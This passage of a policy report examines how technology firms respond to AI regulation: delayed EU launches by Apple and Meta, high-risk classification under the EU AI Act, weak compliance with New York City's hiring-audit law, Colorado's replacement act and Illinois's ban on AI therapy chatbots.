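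It is less clear whether the Act left Apple no choice. Apple claims that regulators accepted none of its proposals over several months, but the EU holds Apple responsible, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026) notes that Apple gave no date this time. In October, the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman thought Europeans would have to wait at least another five months or so, until about March 2027.

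Meta's delays have shortened. Its agent Muse, which can book trips and shop for its user, launched in the US on 8 September 2026. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced its arrival in the EU on 7 December, a delay of three months, down from 18. Faisal's *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU* (2026) reports that Britain got Muse only two weeks before the EU, so EU-specific rules probably explain little of the delay.

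### Pressure on lawmakers, or waiting for an answer

Many European policymakers believe that American companies hold products back to make a political point, according to an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank. The companies say they are only being prudent. Gurman sides with the policymakers on Siri AI, whose delay he sees as a way to put pressure on the Commission (van Genabith, 2026, *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*).

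Meta was lobbying while it withheld its models. In September 2024 it drafted an open letter, which more than 50 companies signed, including Ericsson, Klarna and Spotify. The signatories asked for a modernised GDPR and warned that Europeans would miss out on new technology. In February 2025 Meta said it was ready to take its complaints about EU regulation to the US president. Meta gives its Llama models away, so it lost little revenue by refusing them to European companies, and those companies were well placed to complain to their own governments.

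A paid or ad-funded product is different, because a company that keeps it out of the EU, a market of 448 million people, loses customers to rivals that don't. Meta complained that Google and OpenAI were already training on European data. If so, unclear law did not force every company to stop. Meta may have had more to fear, though, because it had told the regulator its plans in advance and wanted to train on its own users' posts.

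Companies' actions after regulators gave them an answer are better evidence of their motives than their statements. If they withheld models mainly to change the law, they should have kept doing so while lawmakers might still give way. Markeviciute, in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, writes that when the GovAI study came out, the European Parliament was considering the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to ease the data rules for AI developers. Although this was a good time to hold models back, the study found no late or missing public releases in the first five months of 2026. Meta also scheduled its training for five months after the data protection board's opinion, without waiting for a new law. For language models in general, waiting for regulators' answers explains the pattern better than lobbying does.

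Legal uncertainty explains the restriction on Llama's image-capable models less well, because the restriction outlasted the uncertainty that Meta had given as its reason. Meta may have been putting pressure on regulators, or it may have moved on to its Muse models and seen little point in rewriting the licences of old ones. A company can also be unsure of the rules and want to press regulators at the same time. If it would wait for the regulator anyway, it loses almost nothing by complaining in public about the wait.

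European consumer groups reject the idea that a delay is a loss. Jackson quotes Sébastien Pant of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, as saying that if a company can't guarantee that its product respects the law, "consumers are not missing out". Věra Jourová, the commissioner who led the work on the GDPR, told CEPA it was acceptable for Europeans to get a technology "one, two months, half a year later than somewhere else". This view makes sense for the training pause, which won Meta's users a working objection form, but little sense for the Llama licence, because Europeans can still use the same models in any product that a foreign company sells them.

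## Deciding which systems are high-risk under the EU AI Act

Apart from its bans, the AI Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software that scores job applicants or rates borrowers. The providers of these systems, the firms that develop and sell them, will have to manage risks, check their training data, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible and run a quality management system. The first of these duties take effect on 2 December 2027.

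For most firms, the EU AI Act makes it cheaper to keep a doubtful system out of the high-risk category than to put it in. A common prediction is that firms will instead overcomply by labelling every doubtful system high-risk, which may be right for some large firms. *AI Act* (2023), a study of 106 systems by appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes AI in business, assumed that firms in doubt would tend to choose the high-risk category.

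### How a provider classifies a system

Article 6 of the Act, which the European Commission reproduces on its *Article 6* web page, sets out two ways a system can be classed as high-risk.

The first route is for products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment, a check by an outside body before sale. Lawmakers narrowed this route in July 2026 with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act. Systems used only for convenience, performance or service efficiency no longer count as safety components, unless their failure would endanger people. Software that stops a lift when a door jams would still count, but software that shortens waiting times normally would not. The lawmakers explained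 that providers could not apply the old definition with confidence, which risked extending the high-risk category too far. They evidently took the prediction of over-labelling seriously, though they cited no cases of it.

The second route is a list of uses in eight areas:

1. biometrics, such as face recognition
2. critical infrastructure
3. education and vocational training
4. employment and the management of workers
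5. essential private and public services, including credit and benefits
6. law enforcement
7. migration, asylum and border control
8. justice and democratic processes

A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if it serves one of the specific uses listed there. Rating a person's creditworthiness is listed, for example, but rating a company's is not. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, treats the provider's intended purpose as the deciding factor. A listed use remains on the list even if a person checks the results.

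A provider can still claim an exemption for a system with a listed use if the system does only one of four things:

- **A narrow procedural task.** One example in the guidelines is sorting school applications by the grade the pupil is applying for.
- **Improving work that a person has already finished,** such as tidying up the language of a report.
- **Detecting patterns in past decisions,** such as a teacher's inconsistent grading, so that a person can review them.
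- **Preparing for an assessment,** for example by indexing the files or finding the relevant legal provisions.

The Commission wants providers to read these exemptions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect people's rights, but providers decide for themselves whether they qualify.

A system that profiles people cannot qualify for an exemption. Profiling, a term the Act borrows from the GDPR, means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. Merely grouping people by age or height does not necessarily count, because it involves no judgement or prediction.

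A provider that claims an exemption must write down its reasoning before it sells the system, register the system in an EU database and give the written assessment to any national authority that asks for it. The 2026 amendment kept registration but no longer requires providers to enter a summary of why they think the exemption applies, so the public will see which exemption a firm has claimed but not its reasoning.

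### A tool that sorts job applications

Suppose a start-up sells software that helps employers handle job applications. The software isn't part of a lift or a medical device, so the product route does not apply. But recruitment is a listed use, and the European Commission's online overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk system. Whether the start-up can claim an exemption depends on what the software does with the applications. The answers below follow the examples in the Commission's draft.

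| What the software does | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Converts CVs to one format and puts degrees into standard categories | Exempt | Prepares for an assessment without judging anyone |
| Shows each applicant's work history unaltered | Possibly not a listed use at all | Makes no assessment |
| Finds people who meet the recruiter's criteria and makes a shortlist | High-risk | Affects who gets considered |
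| Scores applicants, leaving the decision to a recruiter | High-risk | Influences the decision, and normally involves profiling |
| Combines the format converter with the scoring | High-risk | The Commission assesses the combined system as a whole |

The Act clearly does not exempt the scoring tool, so labelling it high-risk would not be overcompliance.

Small differences in design matter much more in the middle of the range. The Commission would exempt software that writes a job description from tasks and qualifications chosen by a recruiter. If the software chooses the qualifications itself, it is high-risk, because they affect who can get the job. A start-up could leave the high-risk category by removing that feature. This would be a real change to the product, and lawmakers would probably welcome it, since a person would again decide what the job requires.

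The profiling rule can also surprise providers, because a hiring tool can lose its exemption for profiling recruiters rather than applicants. One of the Commission's examples is a tool that compares recruiters' decisions with past patterns to find inconsistencies. It would seem to qualify for the third exemption, but it loses it because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

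### What each choice costs

Estimates of what the full duties cost differ by a factor of ten or more. Researchers who advised the Commission in 2021 estimated that a firm with 50 employees would pay €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to set up and maintain compliance for one product. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, appliedAI Institute for Europe's study of German start-ups, still relies on that estimate. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates of up to €400,000. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives a much lower range for certain high-risk systems, €23,850 to €40,400 each, which it attributes to the Commission. Part of the gap probably comes from the quality management system, which a firm sets up once and can use for all its products. A firm that already has one would be closer to the lower range.

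The fine for breaching most of the Act's duties can reach €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, according to a guide to Article 99 on agentliability-eu.pages.dev. The limit is the higher of the two amounts for large firms and the lower for small and medium-sized firms. The 2026 amendment extended the lower limit to firms somewhat above that size.

The next table compares a small firm with a turnover of €5 million and a large one with a turnover of €2 billion. Each has a system that may or may not be high-risk, and can either meet the full duties or claim an exemption. The table assumes that preparing the exemption costs €10,000, an invented figure, and that a firm caught wrongly claiming the exemption pays the maximum fine.

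| | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | €150,000 | €60 million |
| If the full duties cost €40,400, they are the cheaper choice when the chance of the fine is above | 20% | 0.05% |
| If the full duties cost €216,000, they are the cheaper choice when the chance of the fine is above | never | 0.3% |

With the higher estimate, the small firm would lose less by paying the maximum fine than by complying. The large firm would do better financially to comply if it put the chance of the maximum fine at one in 290 or more. The table leaves out other losses, such as customers who leave, lawsuits from rejected applicants and the cost of having to fix or withdraw the product. These matter most to a small firm with only one product. Actual fines may be far below the maximum, as they usually are under the GDPR.

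The chance of a fine also depends on how regulators treat honest mistakes. Under the European Commission's *Article 80*, a provider that wrongly classified a system as not high-risk faces a fine if it fails to bring the system into compliance by the regulator's deadline, or if it misclassified the system to get around the rules. A provider that corrects an honest mistake in time therefore seems to escape this fine. This is close to a safe harbour for providers with a well-argued exemption file, and it should make careful classification more attractive.

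A short deadline to comply might still force a firm to take its product off the market, because it cannot build a quality management system or repair its training data in a few weeks. Firms may also doubt that a regulator will believe their mistake was honest, especially if the exemption file is thin.

The high-risk label also protects a firm much less than sesame flour protects a bakery, because a provider that labels a covered system high-risk must still meet all the duties and can be fined if it does not. It would also struggle to know whether it had met them until the remaining harmonised standards are published. These are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and the Act presumes that a system complies if it follows them. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a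 research note last updated in October 2026, they had published only one such standard, on quality management.

### Large firms, small firms and their customers

A large software company has the strongest reason to label a doubtful system high-risk. Its maximum fine is very large, it probably has a compliance department already, and it can spread the cost over many customers. But it has the lawyers to write a convincing exemption file and the engineers to redesign a product. If it trusts the regulator to forgive honest mistakes, it might well prefer the exemption.

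A small firm's first high-risk product carries the whole cost of setting up a quality management system, so the firm may be drawn to the exemption or to dropping the feature that makes the product high-risk. If it thinks no regulator will look at it, ignoring the Act is cheaper still. The Act already let small and medium-sized firms write simpler technical documentation, and the 2026 amendment also lets them run a simpler quality management system, which only the smallest firms could do before. This moves a small firm towards the lower estimate in the table, where a realistic chance of a fine could be enough to make it comply.

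Customers could change both calculations. Suppose an employer refuses to buy recruitment software without proof that it meets the high-risk requirements. A supplier that would lose a €500,000 contract will comply whatever the chance of a fine, even if its product only converts file formats. The employer might also ask for a certificate from an outside body, though the Act does not require one for recruitment software, because among the listed uses only biometric systems involve outside assessors. Overcompliance with the Act seems most likely to spread through customer demands like these, since a purchasing department can copy the same clause into every contract without looking at what each product does.

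Other customers will push suppliers in the opposite direction. Firms that use high-risk systems, which the Act calls deployers, have duties of their own, and some will have to assess a system's effect on people's fundamental rights before they use it. The Commission is collecting comments on a template for this assessment until January 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). An employer that doesn't want this work would rather buy software that isn't high-risk, which gives its supplier a reason to say that the software isn't. In 2023 vendors told appliedAI that companies were very reluctant to use AI that might be high-risk. This is hearsay from firms with an interest in the matter, but it suggests that buyers might avoid doubtful products altogether, and a provider that chose the high-risk label to be safe would then lose sales.

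### What the two German studies counted

The appliedAI study of 2023 checked 106 examples of business AI from a public library against drafts of the Act. The examples covered ten business functions, from marketing to legal work. The researchers judged 19 systems (18%) high-risk and 44 (42%) low-risk, and thought that one might be prohibited. They could not classify the other 42 (40%).

Marketing systems were the easiest to classify, with 13 of 14 low-risk. Human resources systems were almost as clear, with nine of ten high-risk. In accounting and finance, seven of ten were unclear. If every unclear system turned out to be high-risk, the high-risk share would rise from 18% to 58%, which looked plausible on the assumption that firms in doubt would choose the stricter category.

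The researchers did not ask any firm how it would classify a system. After talking to EU institutions, they thought most of the unclear cases could turn out to be low-risk. Lawyers and engineers found the drafts hard to apply, which is a condition for overcompliance but not evidence of it.

Lawmakers and officials have since settled some of the questions. The 2023 study found it unclear, for example, whether a company that searches for money laundering because the law requires it is acting on behalf of the police. If so, its software might count as law enforcement. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission considers almost the same case, an accounting firm with software that detects money laundering. It concludes that the firm acts on its own behalf and that its software isn't high-risk on that ground. The four exemptions also took their present form after the drafts that appliedAI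 used.

The newer study, from the appliedAI Institute for Europe, looked at 628 German AI start-ups and 2,451 uses of their products. A language model classified each use from public descriptions, mostly on the firms' websites, and legal experts reviewed the results. The institute gave each start-up the strictest category that any of its products fell into. It could not classify 69 start-ups. Of the other 559, it classed 142 (25.4%) as high-risk, 270 (48.3%) as low-risk, and 147 (26.3%) as having only transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine.

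The institute concluded that the Commission had been too optimistic in 2021, when it expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. The comparison is misleading because the Commission counted applications and the institute counted firms. The start-ups had about four uses each, so if each use independently had a 7% chance of being high-risk, about a quarter of the firms would have at least one high-risk use. A firm's products tend to resemble each other, so the share of high-risk uses is probably above 7%, but it could easily be within the Commission's range.

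The share of unclear cases fell from 40% in the first study to 11% in the second. The law may have become easier to apply, but the studies differ too much for the fall to prove it. For example, a start-up with one clearly high-risk product counts as high-risk in the second study, even if its other products are unclear cases. Website copy is also unreliable evidence of what software does, because it may say that a product "ranks" candidates when it only sorts files, or leave out an important feature.

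Like the older study, the newer one relies on the researchers' own classifications, so it cannot show whether the start-ups would put their products in a higher or lower risk category. Testing the prediction would require asking firms to classify their systems and having independent lawyers classify the same ones. If the firms' answers were stricter than the lawyers', that would support the prediction.

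The institute checked whether start-ups in the high-risk category received less private funding, as they might if investors expected the rules to be a heavy burden. It found no difference between the categories. Investors may expect the duties to be cheap, expect firms to avoid them, or not have thought about them yet. The institute warns against drawing strong conclusions from the result.

### Lawful ways out of the category

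Yew and her colleagues, computer scientists at Brown University and Cambridge, predict that firms will under-label their systems rather than over-label them. They study "avoision", a blend of avoidance and evasion, which they define as conduct that obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose and saves the firm money. They expect firms to try it at three levels.

A firm can arrange its business so that the Act doesn't apply. The Act defines an AI system as one that works with some degree of autonomy, so a firm might add a person who formally approves every output and then argue that the system has no autonomy. People tend to rely too much on advice from machines, so this approval might not reduce the risk. Researchers compare this to seed producers who responded to EU rules on genetically modified crops by altering plants with radiation and chemicals, methods the rules did not cover.

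The Act exempts some open-source and research projects, and a firm could present a commercial product as one of these. Japan similarly used a research exemption in the international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year.

A firm can stay within the Act but move its product to a category with lighter rules. Chrysler did something similar when it designed a car to count as a light truck under American environmental rules. Light trucks were subject to an import tax, so the company imported the vehicles as passenger cars and then removed the rear seats to turn them back into trucks.

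The examples show that firms do these things when enough money is at stake, but none of them involves AI rules. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that there is little documentation so far of firms avoiding the AI Act in this way. Their argument is based on incentives, like Paz's prediction that developers will split up or rebrand their systems, but it has better precedents.

The European Commission has tried to close some of these loopholes in its draft guidelines. Several AI systems that together influence a decision about someone count as one system, so a firm can't avoid the high-risk category by selling a scoring tool in pieces. A provider also can't avoid it just by requiring a person to check the results. These passages don't address the separate claim that a system with human approval isn't an AI system at all. A provider can still influence whether its system counts as high-risk by how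 it describes the intended purpose. A start-up might relabel its software as a tool for "organising" applications and leave out of the manual that most customers use it to reject people. A regulator who suspected this would have to show that the firm meant its customers to use the software for that purpose.

### A rule that has not started

The high-risk duties for the eight listed areas were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than a week before that date, Regulation 2026/1744 came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. The lawmakers justified the delay by saying that the standards were late, many national authorities were not ready, and starting on time would have made compliance much more expensive.

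The postponement also covers the classification rules in Article 6. No provider has to classify a system, document an exemption or register one today, and no regulator can fine a firm for getting it wrong. Firms' current statements about their classifications are therefore evidence of what they expect or hope for, not of how they respond to the rule.

The Commission's guidelines are not settled either. The Act required them by 2 February 2026, and the Commission published its draft more than three months late. It still called them a draft in September on its help page, *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, and no final version seems to have followed. Datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* points out that even a final version will not be binding, because the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over what the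 Act means. A firm that relies on one of the Commission's examples can expect the regulator to agree with it, but a court may not.

The new dates create another lawful way out. The duties will not apply to a system already on the market when they start, unless the provider later makes significant changes to its design. A start-up that launches its scoring tool in November 2027 can go on selling copies of it to private employers for years without meeting any high-risk duty. (Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.)

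This gives firms a reason to launch early and a reason not to improve a product afterwards. Suppose the start-up discovers in 2028 that its tool marks down applicants who took time off to raise children. Correcting a few settings might not count as a significant change, but rebuilding the model could, which would trigger the full duties. If the firm left the flaw alone for this reason, that would be a perverse substitution that hurts the applicants the Act is meant to protect. Most software firms update their products often and would find it expensive to stop, so the exception may matter less in practice.

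The EU database could provide the first direct evidence of whether firms over-label or under-label their systems, because providers will have to register both their high-risk systems and the ones they claim are exempt. Many high-risk registrations for trivial tools would support the prediction of over-labelling, while many claimed exemptions for tools that score people would contradict it. But a firm that decides its product has no listed use doesn't have to register anything, so the database won't show those decisions. A similar problem has already appeared in New York City, where a law on hiring algorithms leaves employers to judge whether it covers them.

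## Hiring algorithms in New York City: employers that decide the rule does not cover them

In July 2023 New York City began enforcing the first law anywhere to require employers to commission bias audits of their hiring software and publish the results. That autumn researchers checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18 of them. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its software, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the other 373 were breaking it.

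### Which tools count

The City Council passed *Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021) in November 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, took until April 2023 to finish the rules. The law applies to "automated employment decision tools", which are programs that use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a simple output about a candidate, such as a score, ranking or recommendation. It does not cover spreadsheets or programs that transcribe interviews or convert CVs to another format.

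The employer must also use the output to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement when it decides who moves forward in hiring or promotion. The department's rules give this phrase a narrow meaning. An employer meets it only by doing one of three things:

- relying on the output alone
- giving the output more weight than any other single criterion
- using the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, for example by a recruiter.

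Suppose an employer chooses whom to interview by combining a software score (40%), a recruiter's rating (30%) and years of experience (30%). The law applies because the score has more weight than either of the other factors. If the employer changes the weights to 33%, 34% and 33%, and never lets the score overrule the recruiter, the law no longer applies, though much the same people would probably get interviews. The EU AI Act would class the software as high-risk with either set of weights.

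### The audit and its arithmetic

An employer with a covered tool needs an independent audit no more than a year old and must post a summary on its website. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The notice has to explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones between $500 and $1,500, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

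The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the software advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the impact ratio for women is 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8. The auditor repeats this for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Asian women.

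US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without violating that law.

For tools that only give scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median. This can hide a large gap if the employer interviews only the top scorers, as in this invented example with 100 men and 100 women:

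| | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored above the median (what the audit reports) | 52 | 48 | 0.92 |
| Among the 20 people interviewed | 14 | 6 | 0.43 |

Missing information about applicants can also change the ratios. In the first example, suppose another 20 applicants didn't state their sex. If all of them were women whom the software rejected, the ratio for women would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. If they were all women whom it advanced, the ratio would rise to 1. Gerchick and her colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That is the worst case, with all the missing people in one group. When the researchers spread them across groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

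### What researchers found on employers' websites

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) drew their 391 employers at random from a list made up mainly of firms that had recently hired Cornell University graduates and large providers of internships. In October and November 2023, 155 students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages, as a determined applicant might. The researchers checked what the students found and asked employers to correct any mistakes.

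| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had New York City jobs open | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Had none open | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The sample leans towards professional jobs. The students didn't apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers sent by email. But the sample included employers that the researchers already knew had posted audits, which probably pushed the percentages up.

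These percentages don't measure compliance, because outsiders don't know how many of the 267 employers used a covered tool. If only 14 did, every one of them had posted its audit, but if half did, only about one in ten had. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law. The employer may not use a hiring algorithm, may have decided that its algorithm falls outside the law's definition, or may have an audit that it keeps private or has posted where applicants won't find it. The students clicked through an average of 19 pages when they looked for an audit.

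Employers' replies give a better idea of which explanation is common. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. The researchers had no power to check these answers, and an employer that knew it was breaking the law was unlikely to write back and admit it. Some websites told applicants that the company did not rely solely on automated tools, but this does not exempt an employer, because the law also covers a score that outweighs every other criterion. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered, which would be overcompliance if the disclaimer was right.

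Gerchick's team searched for longer and found more audits. By early November 2024 it had collected 116, in 44 reports posted by 31 employers and software vendors. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the comparison has the same problem as the Cornell count.

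The yearly audit requirement gives a slightly better test, because an employer that posted an audit in 2023 had in practice accepted that the law might cover it. The team found a 2024 follow-up to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. In the other 12 cases the employer may have dropped the tool or changed its mind about the law, but some had probably stopped complying.

A posted audit can also be nearly worthless. The rules allow auditors to use test data when there are too few real applicants, and some audits in the collection used scores from a random number generator.

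### What the city checked

The department relies mostly on complaints. People can use its web page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, to report an employer that used a tool without the required audit, but an applicant who finds no audit is in the same position as the Cornell students. In June 2025 Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the department's commissioner, told the City Council that it had not received many complaints. She also said it had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this.

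The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective" and that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer instead. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law.

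The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, note that all 32 came from researchers' lists of companies that had published an audit. The review could therefore catch a flawed audit but not an employer that had published none.

The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a way to find violations without relying on complaints, and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Wright and colleagues had understood the law to give the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it had this power and rarely used it.

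Enforcement may be getting stronger. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City*, a law firm's alert from November 2026, describes a department with more money, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The alert advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. If many more audits appear while the rules stay the same, that would be good evidence that weak enforcement had been keeping the numbers down.

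### Why employers leaned towards doing less

In an invented example, an audit costs $20,000 a year, and publishing it brings a 2% chance of a discrimination lawsuit that costs $2 million, so complying costs $60,000 a year on average. The maximum penalty for using an unaudited tool every day is $547,500 a year, according to Wright and colleagues, so ignoring the law is cheaper unless the chance of paying that maximum is above about 11%. Deciding that the tool falls outside the law's definition is cheaper still, because the employer pays only for a lawyer's memo, which also gives it an answer if the department ever asks.

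These employers do too little because they are unlikely to be penalised, like the railroad in Calfee and Craswell's example, which takes too little care when few victims sue. The vague definition also gives them a respectable reason to do nothing, which a clear rule would not.

The lawsuit risk in the example comes from the audit itself, which uses the same arithmetic as a federal discrimination inquiry. Wright and colleagues point out that no federal agency had promised a safe harbour to employers that published an audit. Several auditors told another research team that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. This is the clearest evidence of deliberate non-compliance, though it comes from interviews and nobody knows how many clients did this. One employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, without explaining why.

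The published figures are harder to interpret. In Gerchick's larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, but only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were that low. The low count could mean that employers hide bad results, but the two findings are closer than they look because a full audit can contain 23 ratios. If each ratio had a nine-in-386 chance of falling below 0.8, about 40% of such audits would include at least one that did. Many employers evidently do publish unflattering numbers, so fear of lawsuits probably explains only part of the silence.

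Withdrawal appeared to be rare. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs, because of the law. The study reports no employer that added a human reviewer to fall outside the law's definition, but the students couldn't have seen such a change inside a company's hiring process. Whether applicants benefit when an employer drops its software depends on how fair its recruiters are, and employers don't have to audit recruiters.

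Wright and colleagues would cover any system that scores or ranks applicants, whatever weight the employer claims to give it, which would remove most of the employer's discretion over whether the rule applies. They would also put all audits in one public collection. These changes would make a missing audit much easier to interpret. But the wider coverage would include employers that barely look at the scores, and some of them would pay for pointless audits or switch the feature off.

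Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices but, unlike New York City's, no bias audits (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). Connecticut courts may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, so employers have some reason to test and to keep the results.

### Colorado's repeal

Colorado passed a much broader law in May 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The original act covered "high-risk" AI systems that were a substantial factor in important decisions about people, such as decisions about jobs, loans, education and health care. Firms would have had to guard against discrimination, run a risk management programme and assess their systems' impact every year.

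Critics said these duties were unworkable, would stifle innovation and burden small companies most. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act, and the federal government moved to join the case. The state's attorney general agreed not to enforce the act for the time being, and on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement. In *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, Levi and Ghaemmaghami think the state was probably responding to this pressure.

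The critics' fears remained predictions because no firm ever had to comply with Colorado's act. New York's experience gives them little support, since most employers there did less than expected. But New York requires only an audit and a notice, so its experience is weak evidence of how firms would have responded to Colorado's longer list of duties.

The new law applies when a firm uses automated technology to "materially influence" a decision in much the same areas. It drops the term "high-risk" and all the duties concerning discrimination. Firms must tell people beforehand that they use the technology, and a prominent public notice is enough. A firm that turns someone down must give them an explanation within 30 days. That person can ask the firm to correct wrong data and have a person reconsider the decision where this is commercially reasonable. Penalties run up to $20,000 per violation,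 but until 2030 the attorney general must give firms 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless it is knowing or repeated.

An employer in Colorado will have to judge how much a score counted, as in New York. A rejected applicant who hears nothing won't know whether the employer broke the law or decided that its software had no material influence. The duties to give advance notice and to explain rejections could also have opposite effects. The notice costs almost nothing and contains no statistics that a lawyer could use, so a cautious employer might post it for every vacancy, even where software plays no part. Explaining each rejection costs much more, which gives the same employer a reason to say that the software hardly mattered. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, provided the attorney general has finished the rules on what those explanations must contain.

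## Therapy chatbots after the Illinois ban

A New York employer can decide in private that the city's hiring law doesn't cover its software, but a company that sells a therapy chatbot has less room to do this because it publicly advertises what the product is for. Slingshot AI's press release *Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy* (2025) introduced a free app that 50,000 people had already tried in testing. It came out on 22 July, ten days before Illinois banned AI therapy.

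### What the Illinois law forbids

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act on 1 August 2025, and it took effect immediately. Under the act (Illinois General Assembly, *Public Act 104-0054*), nobody may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public in Illinois, with or without AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act defines therapy as any service to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health.

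Licensed therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping notes, but they need a client's written consent before AI handles a recorded session. They may not let AI make treatment decisions on its own, detect emotions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients.

The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR), which licenses therapists, can fine a violator up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing. The Act doesn't define what counts as one violation. The operator of an app with 500 users in the state might risk a fine of up to $10,000 if the whole service counts as one violation, or up to $5 million if each user counts separately.

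A company's claims about its product matter in two ways. Advertising therapy breaks the law even if nobody signs up. The Act also exempts self-help materials that "do not purport to offer therapy", and without that exemption the word "improve" in the Act might cover a sleep app or a book of breathing exercises.

General chatbots such as ChatGPT largely escape the ban because their makers don't market them as therapy, as the Associated Press reported in Newsday in late September 2025. The law's wording leaves some doubt about this, because it lists "provide" separately from "advertise", and a chatbot that talks someone through depression every evening is arguably improving their mental health, whatever its maker calls it. It is also unclear whether a chatbot counts as self-help material.

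Role-playing sites are a harder case because their users create characters that claim to be therapists. In summer 2025 the Consumer Federation of America led a complaint to regulators in all 50 states about such characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio. These characters plainly claim to offer therapy, but Illinois would have to decide whether the site or the user who wrote the character is offering it.

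### How chatbot makers responded

Slingshot blocked its therapy app, Ash, in Illinois. People there who downloaded it saw a message that urged them to email their legislators and argued that "misguided legislation" had banned apps like Ash while leaving unregulated chatbots "free to cause harm". Slingshot did not respond to the Associated Press's interview requests. Because the app was free, Slingshot lost no sales by blocking it, and frustrated users might lobby against the ban.

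The message was largely right about general chatbots. But the ban was meant to cover products like Ash. Slingshot had advertised it as AI therapy and no licensed professional conducted the sessions, so the block was not overcompliance.

Earkick, whose chatbot looks like a cartoon panda, stayed in Illinois and changed how it described the app. Its chief executive, Karin Andrea Stephan, said the company had first avoided calling the panda a therapist. It adopted the word after users put it in their reviews, so that the app would turn up in searches. About seven weeks after the ban, Earkick replaced "Your empathetic AI counselor" on its website with "chatbot for self care". The old wording was risky because "licensed professional counselor" is one of the occupations on the Act's list.

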